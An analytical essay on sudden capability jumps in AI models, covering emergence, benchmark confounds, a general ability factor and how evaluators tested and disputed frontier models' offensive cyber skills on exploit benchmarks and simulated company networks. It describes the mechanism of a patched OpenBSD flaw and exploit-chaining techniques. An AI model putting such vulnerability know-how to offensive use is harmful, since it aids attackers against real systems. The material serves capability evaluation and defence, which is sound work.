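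In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained models of several sizes on the same data and compared their test scores with their pretraining loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. On four sets of exam questions and mathematics problems, scores stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then rose. On the two exam sets, they also tracked the probability that the models gave to the correct answer, which began to rise at the same point. The Brier score, a second continuous measure, improved faster after that point but had already been improving before it, which somewhat weakens the evidence for a sharp threshold.

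Chance in training can produce jumps too. Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which determines the starting weights and the order of the data. When they tested the models on sums longer than those in training, the runs fell into a successful group and a failing group. The share of successful runs grew gradually with model size, but a series with only one model of each size could jump from failure to success. The runs still fell into two groups when the researchers used a continuous measure of error. A similar split appeared when they partly reset a small language model and retrained it for multiple-choice questions 80 times. If large models behave the same way, a developer that trains only one cannot tell how much of a jump was due to chance.

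Prediction also remains difficult. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, found that multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast partly because one has to predict how much probability the model will give to each wrong option as well as to the right one. Switching to the Brier score did not solve this.

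A more promising method is to give a weaker model extra training on the task, which can bring out an ability that would otherwise appear only in stronger models. In some cases, *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) used the results to forecast whether the ability would appear in models trained with up to four times as much computing power. But an evaluator must already know which ability to look for.

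*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all. That seems right. The metric is an obvious possible cause of sudden jumps on long programming tasks and cyberattacks, which require many correct steps and are often scored with no credit for partial success. But most of the evidence for and against this explanation comes from small or older models, and recent gains also owe a lot to reinforcement learning and tools.

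### When the test changes along with the model

A new model's score can also jump because the model was given an easier version of the test. A common cause is a larger budget, the limit evaluators set on how many tokens, or fragments of text, an agent can use on each attempt. AISI found that agents solved about 8% of its narrow cyber tasks only when they had budgets of 10 million tokens or more. On software engineering tasks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%.

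Newer models gain more from large token budgets than older ones, according to The Decoder's *UK's AI Security Institute finds standard benchmarks systematically underestimate what AI agents can actually do*. The extra tokens help most when an agent can check its own work, for example by running code. A developer that gives only its new model a large budget will exaggerate the jump, but giving both models a small budget can hide a real one. AISI gives every model 2.5 million tokens when it measures the trend in cyber time horizons. A fuller check is to run the old and new models at several budgets and compare their scores across all of them.

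An evaluator can separate the effect of the model from the effect of its scaffold by running both models in both scaffolds. Suppose the old model scores 40% in its old scaffold and the new model scores 60% in a new one. If the old model reaches 52% in the new scaffold, only 8 of the 20 points come from the change of model. Running the new model in the old scaffold shows whether the new scaffold suits one model better than the other.

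Even if the test stays the same, a score can be inflated because the model's training data included the benchmark's questions and answers. *Line Goes Up?* (Fodor, 2025) cites a science benchmark on which GPT-4 answered 65% of the public physics questions correctly but only 26% of newly generated ones. Some of that gap may come from a difference in difficulty, so it helps to give an older model both sets and see whether the new model's score falls by more. Rewording the questions slightly also helps. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) cites studies in which paraphrasing a question or changing the names in an arithmetic problem shifted scores drastically. New questions cannot rule out a subtler form of leakage, in which a model has learned the format of the problems by practising many similar ones.

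Gradual improvement can look sudden when the models being compared are far apart in size. When Schaeffer and colleagues tested the GPT-3 family, only four sizes were publicly available, and the largest had 26 times as many weights as the next. Gaps in time have the same effect, which is one reason to measure a jump against a trend. Testing intermediate versions also helps. *Cybersecurity Is Proof of Work*, a blog post, quotes AISI's comment on a later version of Mythos Preview that outperformed the one AISI had tested before: "Notable capability jumps do not always require new model releases."

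Finally, evaluators may not have tried hard enough with the old model. Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and it improves with practice. Early experiments suggested that training models to follow written instructions helped only those with about 68 billion weights or more. According to Wei and colleagues, other researchers soon got similar results with 11 billion. Evaluators can check this by retesting the old model with the best current prompts, tools and extra training. If it then succeeds, the ability existed before the jump, and so did any danger that comes with it. That danger may already be present in open-weight models that nobody can withdraw.

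## Why reasoning, coding and cyber abilities rise together

Claude Mythos Preview was better than earlier Claude models at reasoning, programming and hacking. One explanation is that these skills depend on a single general ability, so improving that ability improves all three. Psychologists have argued over a similar idea about people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who did well on one mental test tended to do well on others. Researchers now use statistical methods that grew out of this debate to study language models.

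### One factor behind many scores

Factor analysis looks for a small number of hidden quantities, called factors, that could account for the correlations among many test scores. The simplest version has one general factor, G:

score on test i = λᵢG + sᵢ

The loading, λᵢ, is how strongly the test depends on G, and sᵢ covers everything specific to that test, including luck. If G and all the scores have a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between two tests is the product of their loadings, and a squared loading is the share of a test's variation that G accounts for. For example, if a coding test has a loading of 0.9 and a reading test 0.8, their correlation is 0.72, and G accounts for 81% of the variation in coding scores and 64% in reading scores. In practice, researchers start with the correlations and calculate which loadings fit them best.

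Ilić and Gignac (2024), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests of knowledge, reading, reasoning and mathematics. The models were listed on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Every pair of tests had a positive correlation, and the average was 0.73. A general factor, common to all the tests, accounted for about 66% of the variation in scores, compared with 40–50% in studies of people.

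However, nine of the 12 tests came from the same collection of multiple-choice questions, which may have made the factor look stronger. None of the tests required a model to write code. A set of questions about computer security came closest to testing hacking, but it shared a score with questions about marketing and general facts.

*The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) compared 19 models on five benchmarks, including a programming test. A single dimension accounted for 90% of the variation in scores. Because newer models tend to do better on everything, Krakauer also removed the trend over time, and that dimension still accounted for 77%.

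Some of Krakauer's other results seem to count against a general factor, but they come from very few models. For example, the correlation between a programming test and a difficult knowledge test was only 0.04, but it may rest on as few as five models. With five models, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.87 to 0.89, so the true correlation could be strongly negative or strongly positive. Among the four newest models, the general dimension accounted for only 64% of the variation.

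Krakauer also subtracted the general dimension from the scores. Most of the remaining correlations were negative, which Krakauer interprets as a sign of real trade-offs between skills, but the subtraction produces negative correlations by itself. If five tests depend equally on the general dimension, what is left of each model's five scores must add up to zero. The average correlation therefore has to be about −0.25, close to the −0.24 that Krakauer found.

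The number of factors also varies between studies. Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023) analysed 29 models on 27 tasks and found that three factors fitted the scores better than one.

### Why the correlation proves less than it seems

In a primary school, taller children tend to read better because height and reading ability both increase with age. Among children of the same age, most of this correlation disappears. A model's size could have the same effect as a child's age. If size had a correlation of 0.8 with both coding and reading, and the two had nothing else in common, their correlation would be 0.64 across models of mixed sizes and zero among models of one size, and teaching a model to code would not improve its reading.

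Kearns tested this idea on 4,395 models and 19 reasoning tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64, and it fell to 0.48 after Kearns controlled for the number of weights. A standard factor analysis found one dominant factor, which accounted for 72% of the variation that the tasks shared. When Kearns added model size to the analysis and used logistic curves instead of straight lines, that factor split into two, which accounted for 41% and 36%. Kearns concludes that the general factor is mostly a stand-in for size.

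This conclusion is too strong. When Kearns used the logistic curves without adding size, the factor split in almost the same way, into 41% and 37%, so the change of curve seems to have caused the split. The remaining correlation of 0.48 is also about as high as the average correlation between mental tests in people. Part of this correlation could still come from scale, because the number of weights doesn't reflect how much data and computing power went into training.

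A general factor can appear even when there is no general ability. The psychologist Godfrey Thomson pointed out in 1916 that tests will correlate if they draw on overlapping collections of small skills. Suppose there are 100 unrelated skills, all equally important, and each test draws on 70 of them at random. Two tests will share 49 skills on average, so their correlation will be about 49/70, or 0.7, which is close to what Ilić and Gignac found. On this account, an improvement in one skill raises only the scores on tests that use it.

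Researchers cannot determine what coding, reasoning and hacking have in common from correlations across existing models. They can learn more from experiments that change one part of a model's training.

### What can raise several abilities at once

The most obvious shared cause is pretraining. Models learn to predict text that includes proofs, source code, bug reports and discussions of security flaws, and a larger model trained on more of this text gets better at predicting all of it. In Ilić and Gignac's sample, the number of weights correlated at 0.54 with the general factor, accounting for about 29% of its variation. The gains were steepest up to about 10 billion weights.

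Scale does not help every task equally. Kearns found that model size explained 52% of the variation in performance on a task about comic misspellings of film and band names, but only 12% on a logic puzzle about who is lying.

Gains from reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers may also carry over from one field to another. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained copies of one open-weight model on mathematics alone. The copies that learned by reinforcement learning also did well in other fields, while those that learned by imitating worked solutions often lost some of their general abilities. But when the researchers tested more than 20 existing open-weight reasoning models, most of those that were good at mathematics had not made similar gains in other fields. Whether the gains spread seems to depend on the training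 method.

Hacking suits this kind of training because a computer can check much of the work. Carlini and colleagues used a tool that detects when a program misuses memory, and all 112 bugs they reported to Firefox using Claude Opus 4.6 were real. A developer could therefore train a model directly on hacking. Training the model to debug ordinary software, which gives the same quick feedback, could also improve its hacking without the developer intending it.

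Training on code may help with reasoning too, perhaps because programs spell out procedures step by step. *To Code, or Not To Code?* (Aryabumi, Su and colleagues, 2024) compared models pretrained with and without code. Adding code improved scores on reasoning in ordinary language by up to 8.2% and on general knowledge by up to 4.2%, relative to text alone. The largest model tested had only 2.8 billion weights, so the effect may differ in today's models.

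Other gains come at run time. AISI found that performance on its cyber ranges kept rising as it raised the token budget to 100 million, and larger budgets also helped agents with software engineering. A model that learns to use long reasoning well can therefore improve at both cyber tasks and software engineering, even if it learns no new facts about either.

Long tasks also require persistence, which the ExploitBench benchmark tests separately. It contains 41 flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript, and divides the path to a full exploit into 16 achievements. In some runs, the model can stop at any point. In others, the scaffold prompts it to continue if it gives up before using all 300 turns. Claude Opus 5 lost little by giving up too early, since these prompts raised its average only from 9.62 achievements to 10.14, according to Anthropic.

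Developers usually change several of these factors between models, and outsiders rarely learn which. There is evidence that each factor can raise several abilities together, but it doesn't show how much of the jump at Mythos Preview each one explains.

### The parts of a hacking task

A 27-year-old flaw that Mythos Preview found in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, shows how much of vulnerability research is ordinary programming. When one computer sends data to another over the internet, the receiver reports which pieces have arrived, and the sender keeps a list of the gaps. Carlini and colleagues explain that OpenBSD checked where each reported range ended but not where it began, and that this omission was harmless by itself.

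A second bug made the system crash if a single report both removed the last gap and added a new one. A report could do both only if its range appeared to begin both below the gap and above everything received so far. This could happen because OpenBSD stored the positions as 32-bit numbers, which wrap around to zero after reaching their maximum. If the range began about two billion places away, the comparison went wrong in both directions and the system accepted both conditions as true.

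| Part of the work | In the OpenBSD case | General ability it draws on |
|---|---|---|
| Reading code | Noticing the missing check on the start of the range | Following a large program, as in any software repair |
| Forming a hypothesis | Seeing how one number could pass two tests that appear to exclude each other | Mathematical and logical reasoning |
| Running tests | Sending such a report and checking whether the system crashes | Debugging and using tools |
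| Chaining steps | Combining the missing check, the wraparound and the second bug | Planning, and keeping track of a long task |

A good programmer could do all of this without security training, though knowing the usual kinds of flaw would help. Taking control of a machine requires more specialised knowledge. For one attack on FreeBSD, a related operating system, Mythos Preview strung together 20 short fragments of code already in the system and split the attack across several network messages. Few programmers have a reason to learn this technique. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that they were most worried by the model's ability to turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and then combine them.

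If exploit development needs something extra, two models with similar general abilities could differ in it. Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5 do. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 is comparable to Mythos 5 on many evaluations, and sometimes ahead. With safeguards off, the two models and the older Opus 4.8 got these results on tests of hacking:

| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
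| Open-source programs: targets where the model at least caused a memory crash | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| Open-source programs: targets where it took full control of the program | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: full exploits in 250 attempts | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

Opus 5 found flaws in the open-source programs almost as often as Mythos 5, but was much less successful at exploiting them. The Firefox test measures only exploitation, because the models received the crashes in advance. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) similarly found that Mythos Preview was clearly better than earlier models at writing exploits, but that its advance in discovering flaws was uncertain. This is partly because the security startup AISLE says even some small open models can recognise several of the flaws Anthropic showcased.

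The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 mostly disappeared on AISI's simulated company network, where an early version of Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts. AISI builds its ranges around common weaknesses such as outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords. An agent can make a lot of progress against these by exploring patiently and keeping track of what it finds. This kind of hacking probably depends more on general ability than exploiting a browser does.

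### Was the cyber skill a by-product?

Anthropic said that it had not explicitly trained Mythos Preview to find and exploit flaws, and that these abilities followed from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy. This is surprising because the change was so large. Carlini and colleagues say that Opus 4.6 almost never succeeded in developing exploits by itself. In an experiment with flaws in Firefox, it produced two working exploits in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview produced 181.

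But exploits take many steps, so a moderate improvement at each step can greatly increase how often the whole exploit works. Better debugging and reasoning could therefore explain much of the difference between the two models.

Anthropic says it did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks either, yet the model developed six times as many Firefox exploits as Opus 4.8. Opus 5 was also much better at programming and long tasks, as one would expect if hacking improved along with these abilities.

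Epoch AI estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend on an index built mostly from exploit benchmarks, with a 90% interval of three to 13 months. On Anthropic's general index, the model was about five months ahead. The two indices use different tests and trend lines, so the comparison is rough, but it gives no sign that hacking ability improved much more than other abilities.

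However, a company could leave out every exercise labelled as hacking, say it had not "explicitly" trained a model in cyber skills, and still have trained it on security advisories, competition write-ups and thousands of tasks that involve repairing memory errors. Anthropic's general description of its training data does not rule this out, and the company says only that Opus 5's cyber skills "likely" came from general improvements.

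The most direct test would be to train two otherwise identical models, one without any security material, and compare how well they hack. This would be very expensive at the size of Mythos Preview, but a developer could do it with smaller models. An outside auditor could also count how many of the reinforcement-learning tasks involve finding or exploiting flaws.

A cheaper option is to test versions saved during training. If hacking ability is a by-product of programming and reasoning ability, it should improve when they do. Outsiders have already tested two versions of Mythos Preview. According to Epoch AI, an early version was very close to GPT-5.5 in cyber ability, while the one Anthropic gave its partners in April was much stronger. Programming and reasoning scores for both versions would settle whether general improvement explains the difference. If the early version was already nearly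 as good at programming as the April one, something more specific must have caused the cyber gain.

### Attempts to separate the skills

If hacking ability comes with programming ability, a developer cannot easily remove one and keep the other. In its launch post for Claude Opus 4.7, Anthropic says it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" the model's cyber abilities during training, meaning it tried to reduce them more than the model's other abilities.

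Coding and reasoning can improve without a matching gain in cyber ability. Opus 4.7 was better at programming than Opus 4.6, and The Decoder reports that its accuracy on a test of document reasoning rose from 57.1% to 80.6%. But its score on CyberGym, which tests whether models can reproduce known software flaws, fell from 73.8% to 73.1%, and Mowshowitz judged the two models similar in cyber ability.

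This result is consistent with a successful reduction but doesn't prove one. The announcement doesn't describe the method or compare the model with a version trained normally. A fall of 0.7 percentage points is small enough to be chance, and nobody outside the company knows how much Opus 4.7 would have improved without the intervention. CyberGym also measures whether a model can make a program crash, which provides little evidence of whether it can do the more specialised work of exploiting the crash. Anthropic still released the model with filters that block high-risk requests, so it did not rely on the reduction alone.

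Unlearning experiments, in which developers try to make a trained model forget something, have produced clearer results on a smaller scale. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, reduced a small open-weight model's accuracy on multiple-choice questions about cyberattacks from 44.0% to 28.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing. Its score on a broad test of knowledge fell by only one percentage point. The model kept its general knowledge of computer science but lost basic knowledge of computer security, which defenders need. The questions tested the model's knowledge of attacks, not its ability to carry one out.

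Developers can also remove dangerous material before training. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) filtered texts related to biological weapons out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. It found that the models did much worse on dangerous biology, with no loss in unrelated abilities. The effect lasted through up to 10,000 steps of further training on the missing subject. But the models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt.

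Filtering would probably work less well for hacking than for biological weapons. Much of the knowledge needed to make a biological weapon is specific to biology, so a filter can detect the documents that contain it. The skills behind the OpenBSD discovery come from ordinary programming, and a filter strict enough to remove them would ruin the model for its main use. Filtering might work better for specialised exploit techniques, which appear mostly in texts about security. But an agent with internet access could look up many of these techniques, and a model that reasons well may be able to work some of them out.

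Another open question is whether developers can improve a model's hacking ability without also improving its programming ability. Models adapted for security work, such as GPT-5.5-Cyber, provide little evidence on this, because a model can score higher just by refusing fewer requests.

### Uneven gains

Not all abilities improve at the same time. In *Claude Mythos #3*, Mowshowitz quotes Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry, who pointed out that Mythos was no better at biology than the previous model. Marcus called it "tuned to particular things" and saw no giant advance towards general intelligence. Progress on the WeirdML benchmark did not accelerate, which fits this view because developers may not have trained their models for its unusual format. Mowshowitz replied that a model can come substantially closer to general intelligence without scoring higher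 on every test.

A strong general factor is compatible with such exceptions. Even if a test has a loading of 0.8 on that factor, 36% of the test's variation comes from something else, so a model can improve a great deal overall without improving on that test. The exceptions are evidence against the stronger idea that one underlying ability raises all scores together. They fit better with overlapping skills, some of which developers train much more than others.

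Results can also differ between hacking tasks. Mythos Preview completed AISI's simulated attack on an industrial control system in three of ten attempts. Mythos 5, which scored modestly higher on most cyber benchmarks, never completed it, and neither did Opus 5. With so few attempts, chance may explain part of the difference.

Other dangerous abilities can lag behind too. Opus 5 did about as well as Mythos 5 on automated tests of chemistry and biology, although Anthropic had other evidence that Mythos 5 was stronger in those fields. In Anthropic's tests of influence campaigns, which try to manipulate public opinion, a version of Opus 5 without safeguards remained well below the level needed to run one by itself.

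## How the cyber jump of 2026 was tested and disputed

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, most of the evidence for its hacking ability came from the company itself. Anthropic had an interest in an impressive result, and some critics called its decision to restrict access to the model a marketing move. Others soon tested parts of the claim, though nearly all of them had interests too. AISI belongs to the UK government but relies on developers for access to models before release. The academics who built the main exploit benchmarks let Anthropic run its own models on those benchmarks. AISLE, the startup behind the best-known sceptical experiment, runs a rival system for finding flaws. Semgrep, which published a detailed reply, sells code-scanning tools.

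They also disagreed partly because they were measuring different things: finding a flaw, building an exploit for it or moving through a company's network.

### Ten runs through a simulated company

AISI tested Mythos Preview on capture-the-flag exercises and cyber ranges. The model succeeded 73% of the time on expert-level capture-the-flag exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. AISI still described this as "continued improvement" because earlier models had also been improving quickly. It used the word "significant" only for the ranges.

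Mythos Preview was the first model to complete "The Last Ones", the 32-step attack on a company network. It succeeded in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6, the next best, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each attempt could use up to 100 million tokens.

The averages are better evidence than the three completed attacks because they draw on every run. If three successes fell at random among 20 runs, ten for each model, all three would go to the same model about a fifth of the time. The averages also give a rough idea of how much better the model became at each step. If the steps are independent and equally hard, an average of 16 corresponds to a success rate of about 95.3% per step, and an average of 22 to about 97.6%. Mythos Preview would then have failed about half as often at each step as Opus 4.6. That is a large gain for two months, but less dramatic than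 going from never finishing to finishing. The same assumptions give Opus 4.6 a 21% chance of completing any one attempt, so either it was somewhat unlucky to fail all ten or the later steps are harder.

Mythos Preview failed AISI's other range, "Cooling Tower", which simulates an industrial control system. It got stuck in the ordinary IT part of the network, so the result was weak evidence of how well it could attack industrial equipment. A later version completed "Cooling Tower" in three of ten attempts and "The Last Ones" in six of ten, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. The rise from three to six on "The Last Ones" could easily be luck, but no model had completed "Cooling Tower" before.

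### From a known flaw to a working exploit

Anthropic based its case more on exploits than on simulated networks. At first the company could cite only examples in real software because, as Cheng and colleagues explain, no public benchmark was hard enough. Two harder benchmarks appeared within weeks. Both start from flaws already known and patched, so they measure how well a model can build an exploit, not whether it can find a flaw.

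ExploitBench, by Seunghyun Lee and David Brumley of Carnegie Mellon University and the security company Bugcrowd, tests models on 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine. For each flaw, the model receives the vulnerable code and the patch that fixes it. A program checks how far the model gets, up to running code of its choice in the engine. The program repeats the check with the memory arranged differently, so that an exploit tailored to one arrangement doesn't count. All the models could trigger the flaws. Mythos Preview achieved full code execution on 21 of the 41. No other model did so with the benchmark's standard scaffold, and the only other successful entry on the leaderboard used a proprietary scaffold to achieve it on two.

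ExploitGym is larger, with 898 flaws in open-source programs, Chrome's JavaScript engine and the core of the Linux operating system. The model gets the source code, a description of the flaw and a demonstration that it exists. It then has two hours to take control of the target and retrieve a flag. Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 tasks, or about 17%, and Opus 4.6 on 15, which is less than 2%. These totals count only attacks that used the intended flaw. When attacks that got in some other way are included, the totals rise to 226 and 36, and the gain falls from about tenfold to about sixfold. The sixfold figure may be a better guide to the danger, because an attacker can use any flaw that works.

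A third benchmark shows how much a score can depend on a few tasks. In SCONE-bench, which Anthropic helped develop, models try to steal simulated funds from 12 faulty smart contracts, which are programs that hold and move cryptocurrency. The score is the total dollars stolen. Mythos Preview stole $35 million, about 75% more than the next model. Most of the difference arose because Mythos Preview was the only model to break every contract, including one that no other model broke.

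Anthropic ran the Claude models on ExploitBench and sent the transcripts to Lee and Brumley, who verified the results. It also ran both Claude models on ExploitGym, which researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had contributed to. The standard ExploitGym test switches off some defences that real software has, so success there does not guarantee success against a fully protected program.

A more serious concern is that a model may have read about old flaws in its training data. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. Memorisation could explain much of that gap, though the newer flaws may also be harder to exploit. Memorisation is unlikely to explain all of Mythos Preview's success. For one flaw, the model built an exploit that worked almost every time, while the public exploits were unreliable.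 Lee had once discussed the plan the model used with someone who had written a public exploit, and they had dismissed it as too complex.

### The case against a step change

Stanislav Fort, founder and chief scientist of AISLE, argued in *AI Cybersecurity After Mythos* that cheap models could already do much of what Anthropic had showcased. He divides security work into five stages: scanning a large codebase for parts worth examining, detecting a flaw in them, checking that it is real and serious, fixing it, and sometimes exploiting it. In his view, results depend mainly on the system that connects these stages and the expertise built into it, and much less on having one exceptional model.

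To test this, Fort isolated the code behind two of Anthropic's showcase flaws and asked eight models, most of them small or open-weight, to assess it. All eight detected the FreeBSD flaw, including the smallest, which used only 3.6 billion weights at a time and cost 11 cents per million tokens. The 27-year-old OpenBSD flaw was harder, and the models' grades ranged from A+ to F. GPT-OSS-120b, an open-weight model that uses 5.1 billion weights at a time, identified the whole chain of errors. Qwen3 32B rated the FreeBSD flaw's severity correctly but classed the OpenBSD code as robust. Fort concluded that ability in security is "jagged", meaning that no model is best at everything and ability does not improve steadily with size.

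Fort also showed more than 25 models a short piece of Java that looks vulnerable but is safe. Some small open models got it right, while many larger and more expensive ones did not. This is weaker evidence because it is a single puzzle. Fort first ran the test in May 2025, and Opus 4.6 now passes it.

The release of GPT-5.5 gave sceptics another reason to doubt that Mythos Preview was uniquely capable. OpenAI released it about two weeks after Anthropic's announcement, and The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reported that AISI had found the two models similarly capable. GPT-5.5 completed "The Last Ones" in three of ten attempts, the same as the first version of Mythos Preview. On OpenAI's own capture-the-flag tasks, it scored 96.3%, up from 88.2% for GPT-5.4, according to Axios' *Future of Cybersecurity*, though it still struggled to decide which flaws were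 worth exploiting.

Anthropic had described thousands of zero-days across every major operating system and browser, but Mythos Preview found a single flaw, of low severity, in curl, a widely used program for transferring data.

### Looking for a flaw without being told where it is

Fort gave the models the right function and sometimes a hint, such as a suggestion to consider numbers that wrap around. Semgrep's *Needles and haystacks* (2026) removed most of this help. It tested Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3.6-plus on the same two flaws. Each model received either the whole file or only the faulty function, and each test was run eight times.

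When given the whole file, the models named the right function as their main finding in only one of 40 runs for OpenBSD and two of 40 for FreeBSD. Opus 4.6 reached the right FreeBSD function in seven of its eight runs, but only after reporting a different bug. When given only the function, Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 identified how the FreeBSD flaw worked every time. For the OpenBSD flaw, Opus 4.6 found two of the three components in seven runs and all three in the remaining run.

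Semgrep says that no model found the flaws "without extremely revealing hints", which slightly overstates the result, since two of them did well on the FreeBSD function. But the experiment shows that much of the difficulty lies in knowing where to look. It doesn't show how much better Mythos Preview is at this, because Semgrep didn't test it. The five models also worked from a simple prompt, whereas Anthropic's scaffold let Mythos Preview run the program and test suspected flaws.

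Fort answers that a good scaffold can narrow the search by itself, and that cheap models can make up for their weaknesses by examining everything. Examining everything works only if the models rarely raise false alarms. After a reader pointed out that a small model still reported the FreeBSD flaw in the corrected code, Fort gave the corrected version to seven models that had found the real flaw every time. They wrongly reported a flaw in 13 of 19 runs. Only GPT-OSS-120b was right in all of its runs on both versions.

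False alarms matter because flaws are rare. Suppose that one function in 1,000 has a serious flaw, and that a cheap model detects every one but also reports 10% of the safe functions. In a project with 100,000 functions,

real flaws reported = 100,000 × 0.001 = 100

false alarms = 99,900 × 0.10 = 9,990

Maintainers would have to reject about 100 reports for each real flaw. The false-alarm rate in Fort's test was much higher than 10%, though corrected code that closely resembles a known flaw is probably harder to judge than ordinary code. Fort acknowledges the problem and sees it as another reason to invest in the system around the model. Semgrep points out that a model that can build exploits can screen out many of its own false alarms. But it would also discard real flaws that it failed to exploit.

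The curl result is hard to interpret because other AI tools had already searched the program and may have left few flaws for Mythos Preview to find. According to Fort, AISLE had found five flaws in curl, and its software was checking new code before release.

Firefox is a much larger program, and its developer, Mozilla, fixed 271 flaws that Mythos Preview had found. Mozilla was cooperating with Anthropic but had little reason to exaggerate the number of flaws in its own product, so the fixes are strong evidence that Mythos Preview could find flaws in a large, well-tested program. They are weaker evidence of a jump. Anthropic had already searched Firefox with Opus 4.6, but nobody published a comparison in which that model had the same code, time and budget. The total also does not show how many of the flaws an attacker could have used.

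The two sides disagree less about exploits than their headlines suggest. Fort asked the models how they would get past a practical obstacle that Mythos Preview had overcome in the FreeBSD attack. Several proposed plausible plans, which Fort did not test, but none found the same solution. Fort grants that models like Mythos Preview are distinctly better at this kind of engineering, but argues that defenders seldom need it. That may be true, but Anthropic restricted the model because of what attackers could do with it.

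GPT-5.5's results also do not count against the jump in exploit-building. They show that Anthropic led its rivals only briefly on AISI's tests, which matters when judging whether a restriction was worthwhile. But GPT-5.5 was only the second model to complete one of AISI's ranges, so it too was well ahead of the models available in February. AISI refers to "recent jumps" by both models. It also found that the length of cyber tasks that models can complete was doubling every few months, that the pace had increased, and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends.

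### A network with no planted way in

In April, AISI warned that ranges without defences would soon be too easy to distinguish between the best models. It then spent five months building a harder range, called Zero Energy, which imitates a company that does sensitive commercial research. The security company SpecterOps helped build it, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped review its design.

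AISI had deliberately left a weak route for models to find in "The Last Ones", but it left none in Zero Energy. AISI's *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026) describes the aim as testing whether a model can find and exploit a route through a network whose security design has already been reviewed by experts. The models' only objective was to gain administrative control of the research department's Windows systems.

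AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run. Zorz (2026), in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*, gives the typical time and cost:

| Model | Successful runs | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

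An unrelated technical fault cut short a twelfth run by GPT-6 Astra. Many headlines used GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The two Astra models have already saturated the range, so their results on it now differ only in time and cost.

Can small gains that multiply over many steps explain the change from GPT-5.6 Sol? After 12 successes in 12 runs, one can be 95% confident that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this range is above 78%. Suppose that Sol's was 10%. If the steps are independent, the ratio of the two models' error rates per step is roughly

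ln(0.10) / ln(0.78) ≈ 9.3

GPT-6.2 Astra would have to make about one-ninth as many errors per step, whether the attack has 20 steps or 200. By the same reasoning, Mythos Preview had only halved Opus 4.6's error rate.

A modest improvement could also explain the change from complete failure to complete success, if every attack has to get past one difficult obstacle where Sol narrowly fails and the Astra models narrowly succeed. AISI's dozen attempts were all on one network, so they cannot show how often the models would succeed across different networks. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) also notes AISI's caution that Sol might have succeeded with more time, more tokens or different prompts.

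AISI was especially struck that the Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them, and built or repaired their own tools. It had not seen models do this in any earlier range. The ability may be new, but models had not needed it before, because they could complete "The Last Ones" by finding the weaknesses that AISI had planted.

Several conditions limit how far the result applies to real companies. AISI switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the test measured the models' abilities rather than what the public can get them to do. The network had automatic protection on its machines but no human or AI security team to notice and respond to an intruder. AISI also had to turn off one Windows protection that did not work well in the simulation, and the systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards.

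A setup error also gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. The models had no login details, but AISI says they effectively started in the position of an attacker who already had a foothold. The result is therefore strong evidence about what the models can do inside a network, but much weaker evidence about whether they can break in from outside. AISI plans to test the two starting points separately.

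Other conditions may have made the task harder. The models had no internet access, and AISI notes that better scaffolds, larger budgets or a human guide could improve the results. With no cloud services or real users, the attacker had fewer ways in but also less to navigate.

AISI judged that the results support OpenAI's own "Critical" rating of both models' cyber abilities. The NCSC went further in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), but its job includes persuading organisations to improve their security, so it has some reason to stress the danger. AISI's surprise is stronger evidence, because the result contradicted its own forecast. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the range to last "a lot longer" (Constantin, 2026, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*). AISI has not yet tested other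 companies' models on the range, so the result does not show how far ahead OpenAI is.

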